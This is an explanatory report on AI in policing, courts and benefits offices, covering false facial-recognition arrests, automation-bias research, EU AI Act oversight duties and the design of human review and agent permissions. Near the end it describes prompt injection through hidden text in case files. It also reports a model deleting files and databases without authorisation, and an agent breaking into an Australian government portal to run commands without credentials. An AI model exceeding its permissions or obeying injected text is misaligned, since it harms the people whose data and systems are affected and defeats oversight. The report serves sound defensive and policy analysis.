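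### The steps that police skipped in later cases

Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) reports that the ACLU has identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police have arrested since 2019 because of a false match. The table shows four cases that led to arrests, releases or court action in 2025 and 2026. It relies largely on accounts from the suspects and their lawyers, which some of the police involved dispute.

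| Suspect | Crime | What police apparently skipped | What cleared the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Nebraska | Cheque fraud in Kentucky | Careful comparison of the faces; independent evidence | He was at work in Nebraska |
| Jalil Richardson, North Carolina | Sale of a stolen car in Florida | Independent evidence | Time cards from his job |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee | Bank thefts in North Dakota | Comparison with the bank's video; independent evidence | Bank records |
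| Robert Dillon, Florida | Attempted child abduction 300 miles from his home | A usable probe image; independent evidence | Proof that he was at work |

Richardson spent 86 days in custody. Facial recognition software had scored him as an 85% match, and the only other investigative step Reason magazine could identify was a photo line-up shown to the witness and the witness's brother. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that it is wrong to assume facial recognition was the deciding factor.

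Wendela's *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* reports that Lipps spent nearly six months in jail. It says her photograph was connected to a fake identity card used in the thefts, not to a confirmed image of the thief. If so, even a correct match would have shown only whose face was on the card.

Dillon's case shows how many leads police can ignore once they have a name. According to his lawsuit, as reported in Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), an officer photographed a restaurant's security screen with his phone instead of copying the video, so the probe image was grainy and the face was partly in shadow. The suspect was collecting pre-ordered food, so the restaurant probably had his account and payment details, but the police apparently never asked for them. The manager recognised the suspect as a regular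 customer, but Dillon lived at the other end of the state.

An officer searched a database of number plates and found no record of Dillon's vehicles in the town within 48 hours of the incident. This was useful evidence that pointed away from Dillon, their suspect, but according to the ACLU of Florida, the police left it out of their warrant application, along with the manager's statement.

In all four cases, ordinary records cleared the suspect, and police could have looked for such records before the arrest. All four suspects lived hundreds of miles from the crime. That distance is a good reason to check where a suspect was on the day of the crime, though it doesn't prove innocence, because thieves sometimes travel.

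Calculating an error rate from the 15 known cases would require knowing how many searches police run and how many lead to the right person. The ACLU's list of cases is also probably incomplete. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told ABC News that people charged after a match and a line-up often face significant pressure to plead guilty. Innocent people who do so may never appear on the list.

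### What courts have made of a bare match

Police leaders mostly accept that a match alone is not enough. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said that if anyone brought him a match as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. Florence's police policy required further investigation, and so does a Kentucky League of Cities (2025) policy for the state's police departments. The difficulty is getting detectives to follow the rule and tell the judge how they found their suspect.

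In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith allowed Osorio's lawsuit against Kilmer to continue. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he ruled the US Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. At this early stage, the judge had to assume that Osorio's account was true.

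In the Ohio case *State v. Tolbert*, a detective used a match from the company Clearview to get a warrant to search an apartment. Kessler, Thaxter and colleagues argued in *State v. Tolbert* that he had presented the match as a positive identification, although Clearview says in its disclaimers that its results are only investigative leads. The trial court excluded the evidence, but an appeals court reversed that order in September 2025 and sent the case back, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *State v. Tolbert (amicus)*. A department therefore can't rely on courts to catch a misleading warrant application. It should require officers to name the software in the application, describe the quality of the probe image and list any evidence that does not fit the match.

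### The football match that never took place

False intelligence can also affect a whole group of people. On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group convened by Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend their team's match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, partly because of disorder when the club played Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024. After heavy public criticism, the group asked the police for a written report so that it could reconsider its decision on 24 October.

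The report stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom was against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, investigated for the Home Secretary. Cooke (2026) reports in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that someone at the force told his inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination".

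The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) records that the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs in December that the error came from "social media scraping" and in January that it came from a Google search. In January he also said that the force did not use AI. He corrected this by letter six days later. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence. The officers' use of the tool was apparently unauthorised.

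The report came eight days after the original ban, so the invented match did not cause it. But other AI output may have influenced the decision. The Home Affairs Committee found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search. The letter said, for example, that "people were thrown into the river". Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that one person, a Maccabi supporter, was thrown into a canal. The committee did not specify which of the letter's claims came from AI, but it found that senior officers had repeated some false ones to the safety advisory group and to Parliament.

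People made serious mistakes without using software. The report put the number of Dutch officers deployed at the Ajax match at 5,000, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. Guildford called the larger figure a "professional assumption". The officer who had spoken to the Dutch police had thrown away his handwritten notes. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had led the force to overstate the role of Maccabi's supporters in the disorder.

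The match did carry a risk. Police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" against the visiting supporters. There may have been a good case for keeping the supporters away, but the police gave the advisory group a distorted version of it.

Some of the report's material had not gone through the force's intelligence unit, and the commander responsible for intelligence did not help prepare the report. Checking West Ham's fixture list would have shown within a minute that the match was invented. An intelligence report should therefore cite a source that the reader can open for every claim. A web page that Copilot found might be such a source, but Copilot itself is not.

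### Agents for case files, phones and recordings

An investigation can produce far more material than a detective has time to read. Suppose police in the burglary case lawfully copy a suspect's phone, which holds 60,000 messages. An agent could transcribe the voice notes, translate messages in other languages, search for mentions of the stolen goods and sort the results by time. A language model may also recognise that someone selling "tom" is using London slang for jewellery, which a search for "necklace" would miss.

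The agent may mistake a joke for a confession, or attribute a message to the phone's owner when his brother sent it. It can also count the same evidence more than once. If a face match put the suspect's name in the search log, an officer copied it into her notes and a colleague repeated it in a briefing, the agent may report that three documents name him, even though all three come from one search. For each item, the agent should show where the information first appeared, so that the officer can count the separate sources.

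Finding the relevant messages an agent missed is much harder than checking the ones it flagged. Suppose an agent searches 60,000 messages and marks 40 as relevant, and an officer reads those 40 in half an hour. If she then reads 300 of the rest at random and finds nothing useful, up to about 1% of the rest, or roughly 600 messages, could still be relevant at 95% confidence. A closed case is a better test, because detectives already know which messages mattered and can count how many the agent finds.

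The case for these tools still relies heavily on vendors' claims. Proof News reports that Axon took $750 million in bookings for its AI plan in 2025, but sales figures do not measure how often a search finds the right person. The Manchester trial did not support Axon's claims about its report-writing tool, so police forces should be cautious about any vendor's claims for a search agent until an independent party has tested the agent.

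Claims about speed are easier to believe. Legal 500's *When Does Smart Policing Become A Fourth Amendment Search?* (2026) describes roadside cameras that can search thousands of photographs within seconds for a child abductor's car. It also says sensors can report probable gunfire in less than a minute, even if nobody calls the police. These are lawyers' descriptions, not measurements, but the benefit is clear. When a child is missing, it makes sense to send a patrol to check even a doubtful sighting at once, because a wasted journey does little harm and a delay could be fatal.

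Speed can also help innocent suspects. An agent that spends ten minutes looking for evidence that a suspect was somewhere else could spare him months in jail. Police should ask for this search whenever software suggests a name, and put the result in the file whether or not it helps the suspect.

An agent's ability to search data doesn't give police a legal right to it. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, the US Supreme Court held that obtaining phone location records from Google was a search under the Fourth Amendment. Detectives will therefore generally need a warrant to use an agent on such records, just as they would to read the records themselves.

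### The EU's ban on predicting crime from a profile

Some tools estimate whether a particular person will commit a crime, whereas those described so far start from a crime or a threat and look for the people involved. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of someone committing a crime based solely on profiling him or on assessing his personality traits and characteristics. The Act's preamble lists nationality, place of birth, debt and type of car as examples. It bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which the authorities should judge people on what they have actually done.

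The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The word "already" means that the assessment must rest on such facts before the AI is used.

Police are banned from using an agent to list the twenty residents most likely to commit a burglary based on their ages, debts and addresses, even if an officer reviews the list. But suppose a jeweller reports that a particular man sold the shop a stolen ring, and a witness noted his van's number plate outside the house it was taken from. Officers may then use AI to help them assess whether he was involved in the burglary, because they already have facts that connect him to it.

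Intermediate cases are difficult because the Act does not specify how much other information a prediction must use before it is no longer based "solely" on a profile. A vendor could add one trivial fact to a personality score and claim that the ban no longer applies. Courts should ask whether that fact makes any real difference to the result. A tool that also considers past offences may fall outside the ban, but it would then probably be classed as high-risk.

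A separate rule, Article 26(10), bars police from taking a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the output of a facial recognition search of recorded images. It is one of the high-risk duties that apply from December 2027. The rule would prevent an arrest based on a match alone, but a force could argue that a match and a line-up together satisfy it. Under Detroit's stricter rules, that combination is not enough for an arrest warrant.

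## Setting up human supervision

A signature proves that someone approved a document, but not that they checked it. Before officers can submit a report written with Draft One, they must type their name under a statement that they have reviewed it "in detail" and are willing to testify to its accuracy. They can do this without comparing the report with the recording, or even reading it. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), officers who use another records system can copy up to half of the report into it, 250 characters at a time, before the statement appears.

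To find out whether review works, an organisation has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Experiments suggest that reviewers often catch fewer than they think.

### The flight simulator experiment

In the classic experiment on automation bias, described in *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka and her colleagues had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator. The students steered with a joystick, watched a map and several gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

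The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students without the aid caught 97% of those events, while students with it caught 59%. On six other occasions the aid gave a false instruction, which students followed about 65% of the time even though the instruments in front of them contradicted it.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. Automation bias is hard to notice in an office because average results can improve even while people miss errors they would have caught on their own.

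A follow-up with 144 students tested adding a second crew member, displaying the word "Verify" with every instruction, and training. None of these reduced the number of missed events, but training did help with false instructions. Students who had learned about automation bias followed 2.6 of the six on average, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a more realistic simulation in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though they wrote in a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire. A reviewer's description of how she checks drafts is therefore weak evidence of how she checks them.

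### Newer studies

Students in a simulator have little at stake, and experts doing their own work seem less easily misled. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) points out that many experiments that found automation bias paid online workers to do tasks they knew nothing about. Among the studies that gave experts a task from their own jobs, three found much weaker bias and four found none.

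Weaker bias can still do harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tissue samples were above or below a 25% threshold, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct view because the AI was wrong, and in 29 they corrected a mistake because the AI was right. Time pressure made the errors from abandoning a correct view larger, but not more common.

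BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but automation bias accounted for almost half of their remaining mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. People who already had a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

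Most of these studies concern labels, warnings or single estimates, which are easier to assess than several pages of fluent text. The blind experiment with police supervisors comes closer to reviewing a language model's drafts. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate but approved about as many of them as of the other reports. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI security auditors that reviews this research, cites a finding that people with fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

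### The Dane County trial

Officials can also resist a system's advice and still make no better decisions with it than without it. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court commissioners decide soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return to court or to demand cash bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers tested whether a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment improved these decisions.

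*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with a formula that scored each person from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, and flagged a raised risk of violence. The formula used the person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. Clerks gave the commissioner a printout with the scores, a recommendation, and the history behind them only if the case number ended in an even digit. The commissioner always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job and family.

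*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results. Seeing the score moved commissioners' decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people who scored 5 for new crime, commissioners released 45% on a signature when they saw the score and 58% when they did not. But across all scores, 28% of people in the group with scores were involved in new criminal activity before their cases ended, compared with 27% in the other group. The researchers also found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

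It is difficult to judge whether the decisions themselves improved, because nobody knows how a person would have behaved if the commissioner had released them on a signature instead of demanding bail. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way round this. They count a decision as wrong if the commissioner demanded bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, or released someone who then offended. If *b* is the share of people who would behave well on a signature, then

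wrong decisions = (*b* − released and behaved) + (released and offended)

The researchers can observe everything except *b*. Random assignment makes *b* about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when they subtract one group's errors from the other's.

In interim data, commissioners made the same share of wrong decisions whether or not they saw the score. Those who could not see the recommendation agreed with it in 69.9% of cases, and those who could see it agreed in 75.5%. Following the recommendation every time would probably have been worse, because it called for bail more often for people who would have behaved well without it.

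Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons for the lack of effect: the score distinguished poorly between safe and risky people, and bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of them. If the second reason is right, even a perfect combination of commissioner and score could have changed few outcomes. The trial is also a limited guide for other courts, since simulations in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), based on the county's data, suggest that the measured effect of a score can depend on how a trial assigns cases to judges.

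In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county would print the score for every eligible person in custody from January 2020. The county did not wait for the final report, which came four years later.

### What the AI Act requires

Under the EU AI Act, human oversight of the high-risk systems discussed here becomes a legal duty in December 2027. Article 14 applies to providers, which are the organisations that develop a system or sell it under their own name. They must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, in proportion to its risks and autonomy. They can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for its users to put in place. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

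- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 applies to deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the system. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep logs and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must also tell people if the system makes or helps to make decisions about them, although separate rules apply to the police.

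A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, unless EU or national law exempts police or border authorities on the grounds that this requirement is disproportionate. Separate verification is important because, in Skitka's follow-up, two people watching the same screen together missed as much as one person did. A second officer who already knows that a colleague has confirmed the match probably adds little protection against error.

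Neither article sets a minimum time for review or specifies what share of errors reviewers must find. An office could train its staff about automation bias, give them a stop button and claim to comply while allowing them two minutes per file.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan argues that these policies can make things worse. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

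He argues first that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London who used live facial recognition, for example, judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges regularly departed from risk scores, but often to detain people the tool recommended releasing, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

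If people can't catch a system's errors, a rule that requires them to try makes a bad system look safe enough to buy. When the system fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the clerk who approved the output. Draft One's statement has some of this effect, because the officer promises to defend in court a text that the software wrote.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

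There are good replies to his first claim. Green himself cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Research on experts doing familiar work suggests he is too pessimistic, and Dane County's commissioners seem to have made better decisions than the formula would have made alone. Most of his evidence also concerns predictions, such as whether someone will commit a crime next year, which a judge can't check the way an official can check a summary against the file. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking easier than doing the task alone.

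Officials must decide cases because the law gives them the authority, whether or not they are good at finding errors. This is a reason to have a human decision-maker, but it does not show that having one protects people from a faulty system. Green does not propose removing the human.

His second claim is harder to answer. An agency that relies on human review to justify a system should have to show that its own reviewers catch errors in its files. Public approval is a less certain remedy, because a committee that approves a long technical justification without reading it adds no scrutiny.

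### Designing the review

Suppose a benefits office wants an agent to summarise the medical evidence in 200 disability claims a day. Officials will use the summaries to decide the claims. A serious error, such as leaving out a consultant's letter, could cause someone to lose their income.

The first choice is who reviews the summaries. The best reviewers are officials who have decided such claims without AI and have the authority to reject a summary. They should continue to summarise a few files themselves each week, since automation can erode the skills they need to check the AI's work. Reminding reviewers of their responsibility is no substitute for these measures. In a study of hiring decisions described by BrainFacts, telling users that the final decision was theirs did not reduce their reliance on the AI.

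The office must then decide whether reviewers should record their own view before they see the agent's output. According to *Trusting the Tool*, doing so reduces over-reliance. If the agent recommended granting or refusing claims, the official should write down a provisional decision first. If the agent writes a summary, the official would have to read the whole file to form a view first, which would take up most of the time the summary saves. A reasonable compromise is to do this for one file in ten, chosen at random. The official reads the file and lists the facts that matter most, then checks whether the summary includes them.

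The office has to store these notes itself if the software doesn't. Draft One lets an officer dictate her own account before it generates a draft, but it does not keep the dictation, according to Axon's guide.

Reviewers also need to open the source material, so each sentence of a summary should link to the page it came from. These links are more useful than the model's explanation of why its summary is reliable, which may do more harm than good because explanations can increase over-reliance. To catch omissions, the software should also list every document the summary doesn't cite, and the reviewer should open those first. The missing consultant's letter would be on that list. If the agent produces ratings, the office should display the separate factors, which helped in the hiring study, instead of one overall score.

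### Time and missed errors

Careful review takes more time than managers often expect. If each summary needs 15 minutes, the daily workload is

200 × 15 minutes = 3,000 minutes = 50 hours

A reviewer who spends six hours a day checking summaries can check 24, so the office needs nine reviewers. If it has only three, they have 5.4 minutes for each summary. The office should then limit the agent to 72 summaries a day and have officials handle the remaining claims as they did before.

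The office also needs to know how long officials take to write a summary themselves. If they need 25 minutes, the agent saves about 33 hours a day even after a full review, but if they need only 15 minutes, it saves nothing.

Reviewers will still miss some errors. The office produces 1,000 summaries in a five-day week. Suppose 4% of them contain a serious error and reviewers catch 60% of these. The number that pass is

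1,000 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.60) = 16

All these figures are illustrative, and the office can replace them with its own. The table shows what happens if the agent or the reviewers change.

| Summaries with a serious error, per 1,000 | Share that reviewers catch | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60% | 16 |
| 40 | 80% | 8 |
| 20 | 60% | 8 |
| 20 | 20% | 16 |

In the last row, a better model makes half as many errors, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch far fewer of them, so the claimants are no better off. An office that upgrades its model should therefore measure again how well its reviewers catch errors.

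Adding a second reviewer who also catches 60% would reduce the 16 errors to 6.4 if the two made their mistakes independently. They probably won't, because an error that one person finds hard to notice is usually hard for a colleague too. The real figure would be between 6.4 and 16.

### Audits and disagreement

An auditor from outside the reviewing team should regularly recheck a random sample of approved summaries. She should read the file before the summary, and should not know who approved it. She also needs a large enough sample. If 16 in 1,000 approved summaries still contain a serious error, an auditor who checks 100 has a 20% chance of finding none, even if she catches every error in the summaries she reads. If she checks 300, the chance is below 1%.

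Disagreeing with the agent should be at least as easy as agreeing with it. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that even a little extra work discourages corrections, so an official should be able to correct a sentence the agent has written immediately, without filling in a form. Managers should not set targets for how often staff agree with the agent, or rank them by it. If several officials report the same fault, a named person must have the power to suspend the agent that day, and should tell those who reported it what happened.

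Reviewers should be protected when they disagree with a draft, but auditors should sample their corrections too, because a reviewer can introduce an error or a prejudice that was not in the draft.

### Seeded errors

Audits show which errors reviewers missed, but it takes a long time to accumulate enough cases to measure a reviewer's catch rate. Deliberately planting errors allows the organisation to measure it sooner, because it already knows where those errors are.

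ACLU (2024) explains that a police department can set Draft One, Axon's software for drafting police reports, to insert silly sentences at random, such as one about a flying squirrel entering the scene. In a demonstration seen by the Detroit television station WXYZ, the draft said the main suspect had produced "a convincing alibi involving a time loop". According to Axon's guide, the errors appear only after the officer inserts the draft into the report. She can't copy or submit the text until she removes them.

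Departments can also require officers to edit a minimum amount of the text. In Warren, Michigan, officers have to write only 10% of a narrative, according to WXYZ. That is 40 words in a 400-word report, which an officer could probably reach by filling in the blanks. EFF also found that a software bug had let officers bypass the safeguards on at least three occasions.

The absurd sentences are useful because an officer who leaves one in has clearly not read the draft. But finding one shows very little about how carefully she read the rest. Someone skimming the page would notice a time loop but not the false statement about threats in the Australian test. Officers who know about the "Easter eggs", as some call them, may also search for something silly, delete it and stop reading.

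Seeded errors are useful when reviewers can find them only by comparing the draft with its source. The benefits office could base these errors on mistakes that auditors have found in real summaries. It might change "cannot climb stairs" to "can climb stairs", attribute a doctor's opinion to the claimant, move an operation to the wrong year, or delete the sentence about the consultant's letter. The office should report results separately for each type of error, because reviewers who catch nearly every wrong date may miss most omissions.

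Testing reviewers on more seeded errors gives a more precise estimate of their catch rate. If they find 12 of 20, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 81%. If they find 60 of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. An office that seeds errors in two of its 200 daily summaries would have 100 results after ten weeks.

The test must never harm a claimant. The software should hold every seeded summary until someone has restored the correct text, whether or not the reviewer found the error. For sworn documents such as police reports, it is safer to put subtle errors into copies of closed cases. Reviewers should know that the office uses seeded errors but not when. They should see their results soon afterwards so they can learn from what they missed. If managers use the first results to punish people, staff will have reason to look for the seeds instead of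 reading the summary.

### What a low rate of corrections shows

Suppose the officials correct serious errors in only two of the week's 1,000 summaries. The agent's supplier will probably present this as proof that the agent is accurate. A critic will call it proof that the officials approve everything. The figure is compatible with both, because

correction rate ≈ error rate × catch rate

If the officials find 60% of seeded errors, a correction rate of 0.2% implies that about 0.3% of the summaries had a serious error, which is an excellent result. If they find only 5%, the same correction rate implies that 4% had a serious error, and that about 38 of those summaries reached the decision-makers that week. The calculation works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to find as the real ones.

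A low correction rate can still be a warning. If an office's rate falls from 2.4% to 0.2% within a month, and neither the agent nor the files have changed, the reviewers are probably checking less carefully. Approval times can help confirm this, because nobody can check a 40-page medical file in 20 seconds. But a file that stays open for 15 minutes may not have been read either.

A high rate of departures from a tool's recommendations doesn't prove good supervision either. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a related trial of the same risk assessment in four Utah counties, where judges made their first decision from the case papers alone. The judges demanded cash bail against the tool's recommendation in 53% of all cases when they couldn't see the recommendation, and in 46% when they could. They were clearly not deferring to the tool, but these percentages don't show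 whether the judges or the tool were right.

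## Limiting and recording what an agent may do

Suppose a tenant files a court claim but leaves out a form. An agent classifies the claim as incomplete, emails him at an address he no longer uses, starts a 14-day clock, records that he did not reply and closes the file. Each step looks clerical, but together they end his case without a judge or clerk having read it.

Errors also accumulate along a chain like this. If an agent gets each of five steps right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 49 files in every 1,000 will contain a mistake. In Butler's report, Upadhyay warns that an agent can repeat a fault unnoticed until somebody looks for it. An organisation therefore has to limit in advance what the agent may do and record what it does.

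### Five levels of permission

For each kind of action, an organisation can give an agent one of five levels of permission:

1. *Read*: the agent can search and open records but not change them.
2. *Draft*: it can write text for an official to use or discard.
3. *Propose an action*: it can recommend a specific step, which a person then carries out from her own account.
4. *Act after approval*: it can carry out the step itself, but the software blocks it until a named person approves.
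5. *Act alone*: it acts, and people check samples afterwards.

An agent that can only propose an action is safer than one that can act after approval, because a software fault can't cause an action that the agent has no means of taking. The levels apply to each action separately, so the same agent might route filings on its own but only draft orders.

The right level depends on the action's legal effect and on whether anyone can undo it. An appeal court can reverse an eviction order, but the family may have lost their home by then. Even reading can be irreversible, because a detective can't forget a confidential letter that an agent has summarised for her. The levels in the table are suggestions, and a court or agency may have legal reasons to be stricter.

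| Action | Legal effect | Can someone undo it? | Highest sensible level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route a court filing | Usually none | Yes, if staff notice in time | Act alone, but alert staff to urgent filings |
| Send notice of a hearing | A wrong date could make someone miss it | Only with a prompt correction | Act after approval |
| Reject a late claim | Can end the case | Sometimes, on appeal | Propose |
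| Make a court order | Decides someone's rights | Only through the courts | Draft routine passages |
| Group consultation responses | None | Yes, if the originals remain | Act alone, on a copy |
| Publish a proposed regulation | Starts a deadline for comments | Only with a public correction | Act after approval |
| Demand repayment of a benefit | Asserts a debt | Refunds may come too late | Propose |
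| Search police records | Intrudes on privacy | No | Read, within the approved case |
| Mark a car as wanted | Could lead to an armed stop | Not after the stop | Propose |
| Delete camera footage | Could destroy evidence | Not without a backup | Propose |

Deletion needs particular care. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, relays claims from several developers that the model deleted files and whole databases without authorisation. The summary is weak evidence, but the risk is easy to reduce by having the agent move unwanted files to a holding folder that only records staff can empty.

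An official who has to approve every step an agent takes, perhaps 300 a day, will soon stop reading them. It is better to let the agent take harmless steps without approval, so that she can carefully review the ones that could hurt someone.

### Preparing a warrant application

Suppose an American detective wants to search a burglary suspect's apartment for stolen jewellery. To get a warrant, she must swear to facts that amount to probable cause. Her AI agent may search the records she has approved and draft the affidavit, her sworn statement of those facts, but it may not submit the application or contact a witness.

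She opens the task at 9:00. The software gives the agent access to the incident report, two witness statements and the pawnshop records that police have already obtained, and ends that access at 17:00. The agent finds that someone with the suspect's name pawned a matching bracelet two days after the burglary. Its instructions also require it to look for evidence in the suspect's favour, and it finds that a neighbour described a man taller than the suspect. The agent includes both facts in the draft, where every sentence links to its source.

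The agent then requests the suspect's phone location records, which are outside the approved set. The software blocks the request, logs it and alerts the detective, who can decide whether to seek a separate warrant for the records.

The neighbour's statement does not give the time she saw the man. The agent can add this to a list of questions for the detective, but it has no way to email the neighbour. A leading question such as "Did you see him at 21:40?" could alter her memory, and the defence could use the question to attack her evidence. If she knows the suspect, she might also mention the message to him, and he could move the jewellery before the search.

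The detective finds that the draft describes the neighbour as "recognising" the suspect's photograph, although the neighbour said only that he could be the man. The detective corrects the sentence, approves the affidavit, submits it from her own account and swears to it. A judge then decides whether to issue the warrant. Letting the agent submit the approved file would save the detective perhaps a minute.

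Her approval must apply to the exact text she read, or a later automatic edit could restore the word "recognised". Software can enforce this with a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. When she approves the affidavit, the system stores

H(text, attachments, recipient)

together with her name and the time. It recalculates the fingerprint when she submits the file and blocks the submission if the two differ. Changing a single word changes the fingerprint. The recipient is part of the calculation because an accurate letter can do serious harm if it goes to the wrong person.

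### Accounts, confidentiality and privilege

An agent needs its own account. If it uses a detective's login, it can open everything she can, and the log won't show which searches were hers and which were the agent's. A separate account can have narrower permissions, and managers can suspend it without locking her out. Butler's report also recommends a central register of agents. Each entry should name the official who is responsible for that agent.

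An agent's account should give it access only to the case it is working on. Upadhyay warns that one wrong setting can expose privileged material to an agent, which may then share it across unrelated matters without anyone noticing. Some agents also save notes between tasks, so a witness's address from one case could appear in another. The organisation should store these notes with the case and start the agent on the next case without them.

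*Legal privilege* protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice. If police copy a suspect's phone that contains messages to his lawyer, an agent that summarises the whole phone could reveal his defence to the detective. Someone outside the investigation should therefore remove the privileged messages before the detective's agent receives the data. A separate agent could help with the sorting if it reports to an independent lawyer and the detective can't open its files.

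Confidentiality also depends on where the data goes. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to all the world, and to refuse AI apps permission to access information on their devices. It also says that public chatbots store every question and can use the information to answer other people. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) carries a correction saying that the major chatbots don't do this by default, but the correction came from a chatbot, Claude, and the blogger could not check it without asking another one. A court can find out what applies to its own tool by reading the contract, which should specify how long the supplier keeps the data, who can see it and whether the supplier may train models on it.

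### Text in case files that steers a model

A language model receives its user's request and the case documents as text, and it can treat a sentence in a document as part of the request. Security specialists call deliberately exploiting this weakness *prompt injection*. The white text that the judicial guidance warns about is a hidden form of it, but visible sentences can also steer a model.

The risk grows with the agent's permissions. When a tool can only write summaries, a litigant's hidden text may skew a summary, but a judge who reads the documents may notice. The same text could lead an agent with email and access to other cases to send confidential files to a stranger.

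An agent must treat case material as evidence and never as instructions. If a letter in the file ends "please forward this to all parties", the agent may report that the letter contains this request, but it should not forward anything. Instructing the agent to do this helps, but it may not always comply. A safer design also removes the agent's ability to send messages or open other cases while it reads documents from the parties.

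Software can compare the text in a file with what appears on the printed page and flag any differences. Some will be innocent, such as text left over from a scan. If hidden text looks like an attempt to steer the model, the court should keep the original file and let the party who submitted it explain. An automatic penalty would be unfair to someone who reused a template without knowing what was in it.

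### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI had an internal agent use the internet to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file.

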